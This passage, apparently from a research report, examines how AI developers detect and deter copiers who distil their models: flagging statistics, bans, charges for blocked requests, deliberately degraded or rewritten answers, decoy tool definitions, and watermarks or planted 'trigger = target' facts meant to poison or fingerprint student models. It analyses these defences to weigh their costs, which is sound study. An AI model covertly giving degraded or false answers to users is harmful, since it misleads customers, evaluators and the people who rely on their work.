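Copiers are rare among a developer's customers, so even a small false-positive rate causes trouble. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 1,000,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. It would flag 900 copiers and 999 honest customers, so only 47% of its flags would be right. With Mahalanobis distance's false-positive rate of 14.2%, it would flag about 142,000 honest customers.

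A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose that shared payment details also point to 90% of copiers, and to 1% of honest accounts. If the developer acts only when both signals agree, and they are independent, it flags 810 copiers and about 10 honest customers. The odds that a flagged account belongs to a copier are

(1/999) × (0.9/0.001) × (0.9/0.01) ≈ 81

or 81 to 1, compared with 0.9 to 1 for the first signal alone. The price is that 190 copiers escape instead of 100.

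The signals' independence matters as much as their accuracy. For example, an evaluator's automated test might trigger both a detector of repetitive prompts and a detector of regular timing. The last row of the table assumes that the second signal also flags 30% of the honest accounts that the first one flagged.

| Evidence required | Copiers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
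|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Both signals, independent | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| Both signals, related | 810 | 300 | 73% |

A developer should therefore combine different kinds of evidence, such as prompts and payments, instead of adding another test of the prompts. It also has to keep checking what share of its flags are right, because that share falls as copiers leave. If only 100 copiers remain, the first signal flags 90 of them and about 1,000 honest customers, so about 8% of its flags are right.

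These figures count accounts, whereas Anthropic's published false-positive rate of below 0.1% is for the classifier that blocks individual requests. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 honest requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. Banning accounts after a single blocked request would remove a large share of the heaviest honest users.

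### Choosing a response

The developer can match its response to the strength of the evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, the company can warn, slow down, limit, suspend or close an account that it suspects of a violation, but a blocked request doesn't by itself indicate a violation. Blocking is a reasonable response to one suspicious request because a customer blocked by mistake loses only one answer. However, a copier whose request is blocked learns immediately which wording failed.

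Instead of refusing a request, a developer can answer it with a weaker model. According to Wang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 does this by passing requests that look like distillation to the older Opus 4.8. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes a promise to tell users when the model is switched. It contrasts this with other safeguards, not mentioned in Anthropic's blog post, that make Claude less effective on some requests related to AI development. An undisclosed change gives a copier less to learn from, but an honest customer may build a product on poor answers without knowing why they are poor.

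Slowing an account down is a reasonable response when there is only weak evidence of copying. It limits how much a copier can collect while the developer looks for links to other accounts, but it can make a coding agent nearly useless. An identity check lets an honest customer clear up the suspicion and forces a copier to buy another false identity, though it causes honest customers some delay and loss of privacy.

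A ban makes sense when several kinds of evidence agree, because it is the most damaging response to get wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a Latin American financial app. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* describes how staff lost their conversation histories and connected tools without learning which rule they had supposedly broken. Anthropic restored the accounts and apologised more than 15 hours after Belo's technology chief complained publicly. He said the suspension was apparently a false positive. The case had no reported connection with distillation, but it shows how a mistaken ban can disrupt a whole group of users.

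Anthropic works at a scale that makes it difficult to review accounts individually. In *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it reports banning 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds between July and December 2025, or nearly 7,900 a day. If 1% of those bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 14,500 accounts. But waiting for better evidence lets copying continue. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would collect about 250,000 answers in two hours at the rate of their busiest day.

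### Charging for blocked requests

Clubic reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September 2026, even when Claude produces no answer. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive.

Let *p* be the price of a request and *s* the probability that it gets past the safeguards. A copier needs 1/*s* attempts on average for each usable answer. That answer costs *p* if the developer charges only for successful requests, but an average of *p*/*s* if it charges the same price for failures. At *s* = 0.01, charging for failures raises the cost to 100*p*.

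The charge for a failure may be lower than the full price, because the model hasn't written anything. If a blocked request costs *b*, a usable answer costs

*p* + *b*(1 − *s*)/*s*

A request with 500 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs 4.2 cents at Opus 5.5's prices, including 0.2 cents for the input. If 1% of such requests succeed, a usable answer costs $4.20 when the developer charges full price for failures, but only 24 cents when it charges just for the input on failures.

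Charging works only as well as the filter behind it. A copier who finds a wording that succeeds half the time pays at most 2*p* per answer, and one who uses stolen cards or free credit may not be deterred by the charge at all.

If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest customers' requests and they have to send those again, their bills as a group rise by only about 0.1%. But the mistakes probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles copying. A researcher who has 20% of requests blocked would pay 25% more for each answer. Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests only where its filters' error rate is below 0.1%, but KultureGeek points out that innocent customers may still find the policy hard to accept. They pay for the developer's mistake and get nothing in return, and the developer decides whether it made a mistake.

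Refunds after a successful appeal would meet part of this objection, but few people will appeal over a few cents. The developer could instead make each account's first 20 blocked requests free, which would cover most honest customers. But a copier with 24,000 accounts would then have 480,000 free blocked requests. At a 1% success rate, it could get about 4,800 usable answers before paying for any blocked request.

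## Changing answers so that they teach less

A developer may suspect an account of copying its model without having enough evidence to close it, and some copiers never look suspicious. These accounts still receive answers, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the answers useful to readers while making them poor material for training another model.

The idea relies on a student model learning from every token of an answer. Someone who asks how many eggs are left in a box wants the number and perhaps the method, and doesn't care whether a sentence begins with "so" or "hence". But that choice can push a student model trained on the answer in the wrong direction.

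A developer can change its model's answers so that they are less useful for training a copy, which researchers call output perturbation. It can change how the model picks each word, have another model rewrite the reasoning, or retrain the model so that its ordinary answers make poor training data. It can also give suspected copiers decoys or answers from a weaker model. All of these methods have to harm the copy more than they harm the customer.

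### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling in 2025, and most later work tests itself against it. The method changes the probabilities from which the teacher draws each token. If the teacher gives token *a* the probability *p*(*a*), and *τ* is the temperature, then Libon and colleagues write the new probability as

*p*′(*a*) ∝ exp[log *p*(*a*)/*τ* + *λ* Δ(*a*)]

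The penalty Δ(*a*) estimates how much learning to produce *a* would worsen a student's performance, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. At *λ* = 0 the teacher samples as usual.

The developer doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it estimates the penalty with a proxy student, a small model of its own.

1. Before serving any customers, the developer measures the proxy's loss on a task such as maths. It calculates the gradient *g*, the direction in which a change of weights raises that loss fastest.
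2. It makes two copies of the proxy. One has its weights moved a small distance *ε* along *g*, which makes it slightly worse at maths, and the other has them moved the opposite way, which makes it slightly better.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies give their own probabilities for it, and the penalty is

Δ(*a*) = [log *q*worse(*a*) − log *q*better(*a*)] / 2*ε*

If the worse copy assigns a higher probability to a token than the better copy does, training on that token should move a similar student towards the worse copy. The formula makes the teacher produce such tokens more often.

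Suppose the teacher is partway through a sum, the temperature is 1, and three words could come next. The penalties in this example are invented.

| Next word | Penalty Δ | Probability at *λ* = 0 | At *λ* = 0.05 | At *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0 | 70% | 58% | 42% |
| "hence" | 10 | 29.9% | 41% | 49% |
| An irrelevant word | 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Replacing "so" with "hence" does the reader no harm. But the setting that makes "hence" the most likely word also gives the irrelevant word a 9% chance, and a long answer contains many such choices.

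Savani and colleagues used the 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher. The proxy was a smaller Qwen model and the student was a Llama model with 3 billion weights, so the penalty had to work across model families. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%. This made the student less accurate than if it had never trained on the answers. Raising the teacher's temperature until the teacher lost the same amount of accuracy barely affected the student.

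A 20% loss of accuracy is large for a product that customers pay for. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, think that even a 10% relative loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept. Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage, because an answer can end with the right number and still be unusable to the customer. Libon and colleagues found irrelevant words at the start of paragraphs and repeated nonsense, which ran long because a model that has repeated itself a few times becomes likely to continue. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switch to another language even though the question was in English.

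### Paraphrases and wrong answers

Simpler changes don't need a proxy student. Besides removing the working, Jiang tried paraphrasing the teacher's answers, cutting them short and replacing some with deliberately wrong ones. The table gives scores on the same 500 competition maths problems. The teacher's scores, calculated from the relative losses Jiang reports, show the performance a customer would get.

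| Change to the answers | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrase | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 5% of prompts | 66.6% | 75.4% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Most of these changes harmed the customer more than the student. With 30% wrong answers, the teacher lost 18 points and the student about one. The customer relies on each answer separately, while the student learns from thousands and picks up what most of them have in common. Muennighoff and colleagues had also trained a student that learned well from many wrong solutions. In Jiang's test, though, the wrong answers lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Paraphrasing lowered the teacher's score on a programming test by 9 to 12% and hardly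 changed the student's.

The last row is hard to interpret. Jiang removed the working after the teacher had finished each answer, so the final results should have survived, yet the teacher's score collapsed. Removing the working may have damaged many of the results, in which case bad data would explain some of the student's drop. Providers that hide a separate reasoning trace still return the whole answer, so their customers should lose much less.

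### Rewriting aimed at the student

Jiang's paraphraser was meant to keep the meaning of each answer, and the student could learn from that meaning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instead used a model to rewrite answers so that the reasoning would be bad to train on, while the final answer stayed correct and the text coherent.

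They found the best instruction by trial. One language model proposed several instructions, and a second rewrote the teacher's traces according to each. The researchers then trained proxy students on the original and the rewritten traces and scored each instruction by

score = Σ (accuracy after original traces − accuracy after rewritten traces)

summed over the proxy students. The first model saw the scores and proposed new instructions. Other versions of the method changed the text by following gradients, as antidistillation sampling does, but these did less damage to the students.

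The teacher was again the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, and the students had 1 to 3 billion weights. With the best instruction, student accuracy fell by as much as 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. Stronger students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the bad reasoning more thoroughly.

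Accuracy rose because the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, corrected the teacher's mistakes. It has about 17 times as many weights as the teacher. A developer selling its best model has no stronger one to do the rewriting, and a weaker one might introduce errors instead of removing them. The developer would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

Ma and colleagues also tested ways a copier might respond to the defence. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces made the students even worse, and so did a training method that gives more weight to the informative steps. However, the paraphraser broke up the structure of the reasoning further, whereas a capable model might repair it. And since the final answers are still correct, a copier can discard the reasoning and use the answers to check its own model's attempts, just as it can when the reasoning is hidden.

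In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed DOGe, which retrains only the teacher's final layer. That layer scores the possible next tokens, and the retraining moves the teacher's predictions away from those of a proxy student. This adds no computation when the teacher answers. But according to Ma and colleagues, the text sometimes reads unnaturally, the teacher loses more accuracy than with rewriting, and the developer can't adjust the strength of the protection without retraining.

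Liu and colleagues tested all three defences against the same copying methods, using a Qwen teacher with 72 billion weights, a student with 7 billion, and 1,000 requests. Antidistillation sampling weakened the student when the copier wrote its own questions and follow-ups, but had little effect against two methods that drew prompts from a fixed pool. DOGe's results were mixed, and rewriting weakened students more consistently, but only modestly. The large effects in the original papers came from small students trained on narrow maths data, and may depend on that setting.

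### Decoys and weaker models

A developer can also plant false information in a conversation, meant to mislead only a model trained on it. Libon and colleagues describe a source code leak from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which revealed that the API silently added made-up tool definitions to the instructions for its sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. They give no measurement of how well this works.

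Some providers may switch users suspected of copying a model to a weaker one, as reportedly happens with Claude Fable 5. The advantage is that every answer is still a genuine attempt. But the weaker model may not be a much worse teacher, because a student model can have trouble learning from a teacher that is too much more capable. The switch protects the skills that only the newest model has, and may do little to protect the rest.

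### Copiers who clean their data

The first test of antidistillation sampling assumed a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on the answer. Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich studied what happens when the copier makes a little more effort. They describe a copier by its query budget *Q*, its data budget *D*, and an interface profile, which lists what the API lets a customer send and see. Their tests used the same models as the first test and fixed *D* at 5,231 prompts from GSM8K.

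They began with a copier limited to 5,231 requests. Before training, the copier deleted the repeated passages from the answers, which cost nothing and required no knowledge of the defence. This recovered much of the lost accuracy and made the answers worth training on again at every strength of the defence that left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

Next they let the copier repeat a prompt when the answer was wrong. With twice as many requests as prompts, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the defence's three weakest settings. At those settings, the defence had in effect doubled the copier's bill, which on the earlier assumptions would rise from $640,000 to $1.28 million for 16 million short answers. That is a real cost, but it would not stop a large laboratory.

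The student gained about another 5 percentage points when the copier could use prefill to supply one ordinary word to start the teacher's answer. The penalty most easily changes the teacher's choice when several words are about equally likely. Fixing the first word makes the following words more predictable, so the penalty changes fewer of them. Anthropic has removed prefill from its recent models, but a developer that still offers it would get less protection from this defence than the original test suggested.

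*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the copier no extra requests. Instead, the copier adjusts how much its student learns from each answer. It estimates a value *v*, which is how much training on the answer would lower the student's loss on a set of test problems, and weights the answer in proportion to exp(*η* *v*), where *η* controls how selective the weighting is. This is nearly the developer's calculation with the sign reversed, but the copier can use its actual student, while the developer has to guess with a proxy.

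They also propose a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of the proxy student:

*p*′(*a*) ∝ *p*teacher(*a*)^(1−*γ*) × *p*proxy(*a*)^*γ*

Suppose the teacher gives the better of two words a probability of 80% and the proxy gives it 20%. At *γ* = 0.65, the defence lowers the teacher's 80% to about 40%. The defence suppresses the teacher's advantage over the proxy, which is also what the customer is paying for. In the tests, the loss to the customer was fairly small. The table compares the two defences by the accuracy, in percent, of the teacher and of a 3-billion-weight Llama student.

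| Task | Defence | Teacher | Student that treats all answers alike | Student that weights answers | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.00× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.64× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.00× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.85× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.33× |

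On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by about 5 points and the first student's by 23. The student that weighted its answers lost only about 5 points, so the defence harmed it no more than it harmed the customers. The developer also needed nearly three times as long to generate each answer. The slowdown would probably be smaller for a frontier developer, because its teacher would be far larger than the proxy. In this test, the proxy was almost half the teacher's size.

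Altered answers look odd, so a copier can filter them out. To prevent this, Hartman and Choraria (2026, *Hiding in Plain Sight*) designed TARS, a defence that limits how easily anyone can tell its answers from normal ones. They report that in tests with two teachers and four students, it consistently held the students back without lowering the teachers' performance. If TARS works as intended, though, honest customers will also find the altered answers hard to spot.

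### Training after the copying

All of these tests measure the student right after it has learned from the teacher's answers, but a serious laboratory would then train it further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues did this with a student of half a billion weights and a teacher three times as large. They protected the teacher with antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered its own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

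Immediately after distillation, the defence seemed to work. But after reinforcement learning, the students trained on answers from the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the students, and it also made the teacher nearly useless to anyone.

Javaheri and colleagues explain this by the different effects of the two kinds of training. Distillation widens the range of problems that a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more common. The copied answers therefore only have to contain approaches that sometimes work, and somewhat spoiled answers still can.

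They found something similar for reasoning summaries, which are a mild form of rewriting. A weak model expanded the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini into full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, a small student trained on this text performed about as well as one trained on the models' real hidden reasoning. OpenAI's test, described earlier, gave a more mixed result. Javaheri and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on students with up to 3 billion weights and tested only maths, so their result may not hold for a frontier laboratory.

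### The matched-utility argument

Libon and colleagues argue more generally against defences that lower accuracy. Honest customers who get a wrong answer will ask again, and a copier can do the same. A fair test of such a defence should therefore give the copier at least as many attempts per prompt as an honest customer needs. Libon and colleagues call this the matched-utility budget.

If each attempt is right with probability *r*, an honest customer needs an average of 1/*r* attempts to get a correct answer. That is about 1.1 attempts with the unaltered teacher, which was right about 90% of the time, and about 1.4 at *r* = 0.7. A copier's bill for 16 million correct short answers would rise from about $711,000 to $914,000. The change would add about $200,000 to the cost of copying the model and make the product noticeably worse for everyone.

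A budget of 1.4 requests per prompt is still less than the 2 at which the students had almost recovered. But 1/*r* is too low when some problems are harder than others. Suppose the teacher always solves 60% of the problems and solves the remaining 40% only one time in four. It is still right 70% of the time overall, yet the average number of attempts is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

Libon and colleagues estimated the number from their data but left out problems that the teacher hadn't solved in 16 attempts, so the true figure is higher. At the stronger settings, where honest customers need the most retries, the student recovered almost completely with this budget. Strengthening the defence therefore also raises the number of attempts we can expect from an honest customer, and so from a copier.

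The argument assumes that somebody can check the answers. A copier can compare a maths result with a known solution, but it can't easily tell whether a legal opinion is right, so it doesn't know when to ask again. Honest customers often can't tell either, and then they act on the worse answer. The defender gains a real advantage only where the customer can check answers more easily than the copier can. For example, a company can run its own tests on a coding agent's work, while a copier would have to build a working environment for every task.

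It is also weak against a defence that leaves the answers correct. The teacher with rewritten traces made fewer mistakes than before, so an honest customer would need fewer attempts. A copier who kept asking until the answer was right would still collect reasoning that is poor training material.

The argument fails if only suspects get altered answers. Honest customers then have no reason to retry, and the developer can use a setting as strong as it likes, including one that permanently ruins the student. But at that strength the answers are almost useless, so the only advantage over refusing to answer is that the copier doesn't find out at once that it has been caught. The method also depends on the developer suspecting the right accounts.

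### What developers owe honest customers

The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 999 honest customers. If each of them receives 1,000 answers, and the developer deliberately makes 5% of those answers wrong, these customers would get about 50,000 wrong answers in total. A second, independent signal reduces the number of wrongly flagged customers to 10, but they would still get about 500 wrong answers between them.

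A customer who receives a refusal knows that something has gone wrong and can appeal or use another model, but one who gets a secretly altered answer pays full price and has no reason to do either. Altered answers can also harm people who never had an account or agreed to the developer's terms, such as the clients of an accountant who relies on a spoiled calculation, or the patients of a clinic that prints a wrong dose in a leaflet.

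The problem remains even when final answers are correct, because some customers want the working. People use language models to learn mathematics, and an explanation designed to teach a machine badly may well teach a person badly too. Allouah and colleagues measured a related loss by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate traces on whether a reader could identify and check each step. They found that antidistillation sampling produced fewer good traces than Product-of-Experts, and that rewriting could also lower trace quality significantly.

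Changing answers is especially bad for safety evaluators, because their traffic looks like a copier's. An evaluator who unknowingly receives a weaker model may report that the product can't do something dangerous that it can do for other customers. One who checks rewritten reasoning for signs of deception is reading text that the tested model didn't write. The developer could exempt evaluators it knows about, but some of the most useful tests are ones it doesn't know about and so can't prepare for.

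A developer can reasonably argue for leaving altered answers unmarked, because a copier would throw marked ones away. Without marks, the copier has to doubt everything it has collected and pay to check it. Companies also have some official support for altering responses, since US government agencies have advised developers to do it. But a developer can disclose that it alters some answers while keeping secret which ones. Its terms could say that it may alter the reasoning shown to accounts it suspects of copying, and promise that it will not alter final answers, code or safety information. A copier would learn little from this notice that it couldn't find in published research.

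Deliberately wrong answers are much harder to defend than odd wording or an openly announced switch to a weaker model. Jiang's results suggest that they also barely slow the student down. A developer that still alters answers should at least record which accounts received them. If an account turns out to belong to a hospital or a university, the developer can tell it which answers not to trust.

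## Proving that a model was copied, and acting on the proof

A developer's records can show that someone collected its model's answers, but any training on them happens on the copier's computers, where the developer can't see it. The developer therefore has to find proof of the training in the finished student model. One way is to hide a mark in the answers and look for that mark in the student.

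### A mark that survives training

Much of this work builds on the method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the teacher generates each token, a secret key and the last few tokens select a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list. The teacher is then slightly more likely to choose a token from that list. Readers don't notice, but a program with the key can count the green tokens. If the green list always covers half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in ordinary text are green, and more than half in marked text.

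Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted to identify text written by AI. A year later, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model picks up a faint version of the mark from its training text. Suppose the key puts "see" on the green list after the words "we can", but not "show". The teacher then writes "we can see" a little more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on many of its answers learns the same preference. The effect is far too small to detect in one sentence, so the developer has to measure it over thousands of contexts.

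Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, set out a simple version of the test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that it tries to reject, is that the student's output doesn't depend on the key. If so, the student's share of green tokens should be close to *γ*, the green list's share of the vocabulary. Suppose the developer checks *n* contexts that all end differently and finds a green share of *g*. The p-value is the probability of a share at least that high if the null hypothesis is true, and it is at most

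*p* = exp[−2*n*(*g* − *γ*)²]

The table shows how many contexts the developer needs when *γ* is 50%.

| Green share in the student | Contexts for *p* = 0.01 | Contexts for *p* = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 92,000 | 276,000 |
| 51% | 23,000 | 69,000 |
| 52% | 5,800 | 17,300 |
| 55% | 920 | 2,800 |

A p-value of 0.01 means that at most 1% of innocent models would give a result this strong, not that there is a 1% chance that the rival is innocent. A developer that tests 50 innocent models at that threshold has up to a 39% chance of wrongly accusing at least one of them. Lowering the threshold to one in a million takes only three times as many contexts, so a developer has little excuse for making a public accusation on weaker evidence.

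### How much marked text the test needs

Sander and colleagues had a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model write about 100,000 instructions with answers, totaling 14 million tokens. They then trained a student, an older Llama model of the same size, on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The results depended on how much of the text was marked, whether the tester had the student's weights, and whether the tester knew which answers the student had trained on.

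| Access to the student | Copier's answers on file? | Marked share of training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| API only | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| API only | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

One per cent of this training set is only about 1,000 answers. Keeping a file of answers helps because it lets the developer test the student in the same contexts it learned from. Even when the student had trained on only a tenth of the answers on file, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ with 5% marked text and access to the weights. A developer could therefore keep the answers it sends to suspected accounts even if many of those accounts are honest, though the honest customers would lose some privacy.

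The test is cheap even without the weights. Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens from the student, which would cost $30 at $20 per million.

A careless test can implicate an innocent company. To bring out the mark, the tester gives the student prompts that contain marked text, and the student tends to repeat parts of its prompt. Unless the tester leaves out those repetitions, the program counts the teacher's own green tokens as evidence against the student. When Sander and colleagues left them in, a model that had never been trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. After they removed the repetitions, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5. A court or an outside expert should therefore check how the developer ran the test as well as the result.

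### Choosing marks that a student will learn

The 2023 watermark favours every green token equally, including words that make no sense in the sentence. These harm the answer, and a student is unlikely to pick them up as a habit. Xu and colleagues use a proxy student, as antidistillation sampling does, to favour green tokens that a student would plausibly write. If the proxy gives token *a* the probability *q*(*a*), and *L* is the total probability it gives to green tokens, then the method changes the teacher's score for *a* in proportion to

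Δ(*a*) = *q*(*a*) × (1 − *L*) if *a* is green, or −*q*(*a*) × *L* if it is not

Suppose the proxy assigns probabilities of 60% to "so", 39% to "hence" and 1% to an irrelevant word, and only the last two are green. Then *L* is 0.4. The method lowers the score of "so" by 0.24 and raises the score of "hence" by 0.234, but raises that of the irrelevant word by only 0.006.

Xu and colleagues tested the new method on school maths problems. At the same teacher accuracy, it lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. In a separate comparison, they trained 100 student models on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. They assumed that the tester had only API access and no copy of the training data, and they used students from a different model family than the proxy. At a threshold that flagged none of the students trained on unmarked answers, the new method detected 55% of those trained on marked answers,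 and the 2023 watermark detected 24%.

The teacher solved only about 67% of the problems while producing these marks. Ma and colleagues measured 89% for the same model without a watermark, under slightly different conditions. Customers would be unlikely to accept such a loss, and the test still missed nearly half of the copies. The test falsely flagged none of the 100 unmarked students, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a test with a true false-positive rate of 3% would produce the same result about one time in 20.

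A weaker watermark might be enough to detect a real copying campaign, because these students trained on answers to only 7,473 problems, and a teacher has fewer words to choose between in maths than in conversation. In the larger experiment by Sander and colleagues, the watermark did not significantly lower the student's test scores. Xu and colleagues also suggest marking only the answers sent to suspected copiers, which would spare most honest customers the watermark but leave less marked text in the student's training data.

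### Planting a secret fact

Ma and colleagues used their rewriting method to plant a different kind of watermark. A separate model rewrites 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces to include a made-up statement of the form "trigger = target". An invented example is "Harrow's index = heron". The developer later asks the student about Harrow's index, and a model that has never seen the statement has no reason to mention a heron.

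The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the test found the mark, using 5 or 20 questions per trial.

| Student | Found with 5 questions | Found with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The teacher's accuracy rose from 89% to 91%, presumably because the stronger rewriting model again corrected some mistakes. In the same comparison, the green-list watermark went undetected in both Llama students, even with 20 questions. This is consistent with the 2024 results, because Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens when they had only API access, far more than 20 answers contain. The planted fact needs less data because the student has either learned it or not.

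Ma and colleagues then tried to remove the mark by paraphrasing the traces, deleting the tokens around every equals sign, and using a published method for removing statistical watermarks. The mark survived all three, and the students became worse at maths. Paraphrasing made the mark easier to detect, probably because it restated the planted fact.

All these tests assumed that the copier didn't know what the mark was. But a statement planted in 10% of 16 million answers would appear 1.6 million times, and a laboratory that counts unusual repeated phrases could find it. A provider that hides its reasoning traces would have to plant the statement in the summary or the answer, where customers would read it.

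### What a positive test leaves open

Training a model on text from several teacher models dilutes each teacher's mark. If a laboratory takes equal amounts of text from ten teachers, each supplies 10% of the mixture. That is about the smallest share that Sander and colleagues could detect reliably with only API access and no file of answers. The single-teacher tests by Ma and colleagues do not cover this case.

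Later training also weakens the evidence. When Sander and colleagues trained a marked student again on text written by people, the test's p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still very strong evidence, but a commercial laboratory would train its model for much longer, partly by reinforcement learning, which neither of the 2026 studies tested.

Paraphrasing affects the two kinds of mark differently. It should remove much of a green list's pattern, because the list depends on the exact words before each token. Student models also pick up a mark less readily when it depends on more of the preceding text. In one test, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰ when the list depended on two preceding tokens and 0.04 when it depended on four.

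Even an undeniable mark proves only that the student trained on marked text. That text may have come from chats people posted online, or from workers the laboratory paid to write training examples. Sander and colleagues point out that such workers sometimes use ChatGPT.

Posted chats can also explain why a model calls itself by a rival's name, so the name alone is weak evidence of a copying campaign. A model asked who made it gives whatever answer its training makes likely. If it was trained on many public conversations in which an assistant says it is ChatGPT, it may say the same.

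A developer could reduce the ambiguity by using a separate key for each group of suspected accounts. Conversations that other customers post online wouldn't carry that key, so a positive test would point to that group. But each extra key adds another chance of a false match. With 1,000 keys and a threshold of one in a million per key, an innocent model's chance of a false match could be as high as one in a thousand. The developer would also have to rule out that someone in the group had sold or published the answers.

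### Contract, copyright, trade secret and patent

Proving that a model was trained on another model's answers does not by itself prove a legal wrong, because no general rule forbids such training. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary published by the research institute LawAI, Sokhansanj (2026) examines the claims a developer might bring under American law and finds most of them weak.

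Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim, and a watermark could help show that a customer trained a competing model against the developer's terms. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. The account holder may be a reseller or a person who rented out their identity, and a laboratory that buys chat logs may have no agreement with the developer. Sokhansanj accepts that distillation often breaches the terms but objects to calling it theft for that reason, because by the same logic every breach of a website's terms would be theft.

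Copyright fails against distillation mainly because a model's answers have no human author. It may protect the developer's software code, but distillation doesn't copy that code. Sokhansanj also opposes extending copyright to a model's answers, because this would give developers control over what other people do with text the developers didn't write.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's weights and methods can qualify, but anyone with an account can get the model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj sees *Compulife*, the insurance-scraping case, as the outer limit of this law. The court let that claim proceed, but it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code. Another company later brought a trade-secret claim over jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's restrictions), but the parties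 settled before the court ruled on it.

In July 2026, Sokhansanj acknowledged that the case would be different if copiers had obtained full non-public reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported campaigns that extracted hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning fits the definition of a secret much better than ordinary answers do, because the companies encrypt it and train classifiers to protect it. A developer would still have to convince a court that those steps were reasonable, even though its own model output the reasoning.

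A patent covers a particular invention, such as a method of training, and the developer has to publish the details to get one. Someone copying a model can reproduce what it does without using the patented method. Sokhansanj notes that the leading laboratories haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

### False accounts and computer access

Sokhansanj finds more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it as restricting which parts of a computer system a person may enter, not their reasons for entering. A paying customer who trains a rival model on the answers therefore probably doesn't break the law, but a copier who returns under a false name after being banned by the developer might. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people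 who entered other people's credentials on a public website to reach protected records.

If this reading is right, the developer's account records may be its most useful legal evidence. They show that the developer withdrew permission with each ban and that the copier ignored the bans by opening false replacement accounts. A watermark would support the case by showing why the copier wanted access, but the offence wouldn't depend on it.

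Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* also treats the CFAA as a more direct fit than trade-secret law, but argues that neither law would do much against people in China, because American prosecutors could rarely bring them to court. It therefore recommends sanctions, arguing that copiers will continue as long as they expect large benefits and almost no penalty. Sokhansanj, by contrast, wants the government to study how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities before it takes stronger measures.

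### The charge that developers did the same

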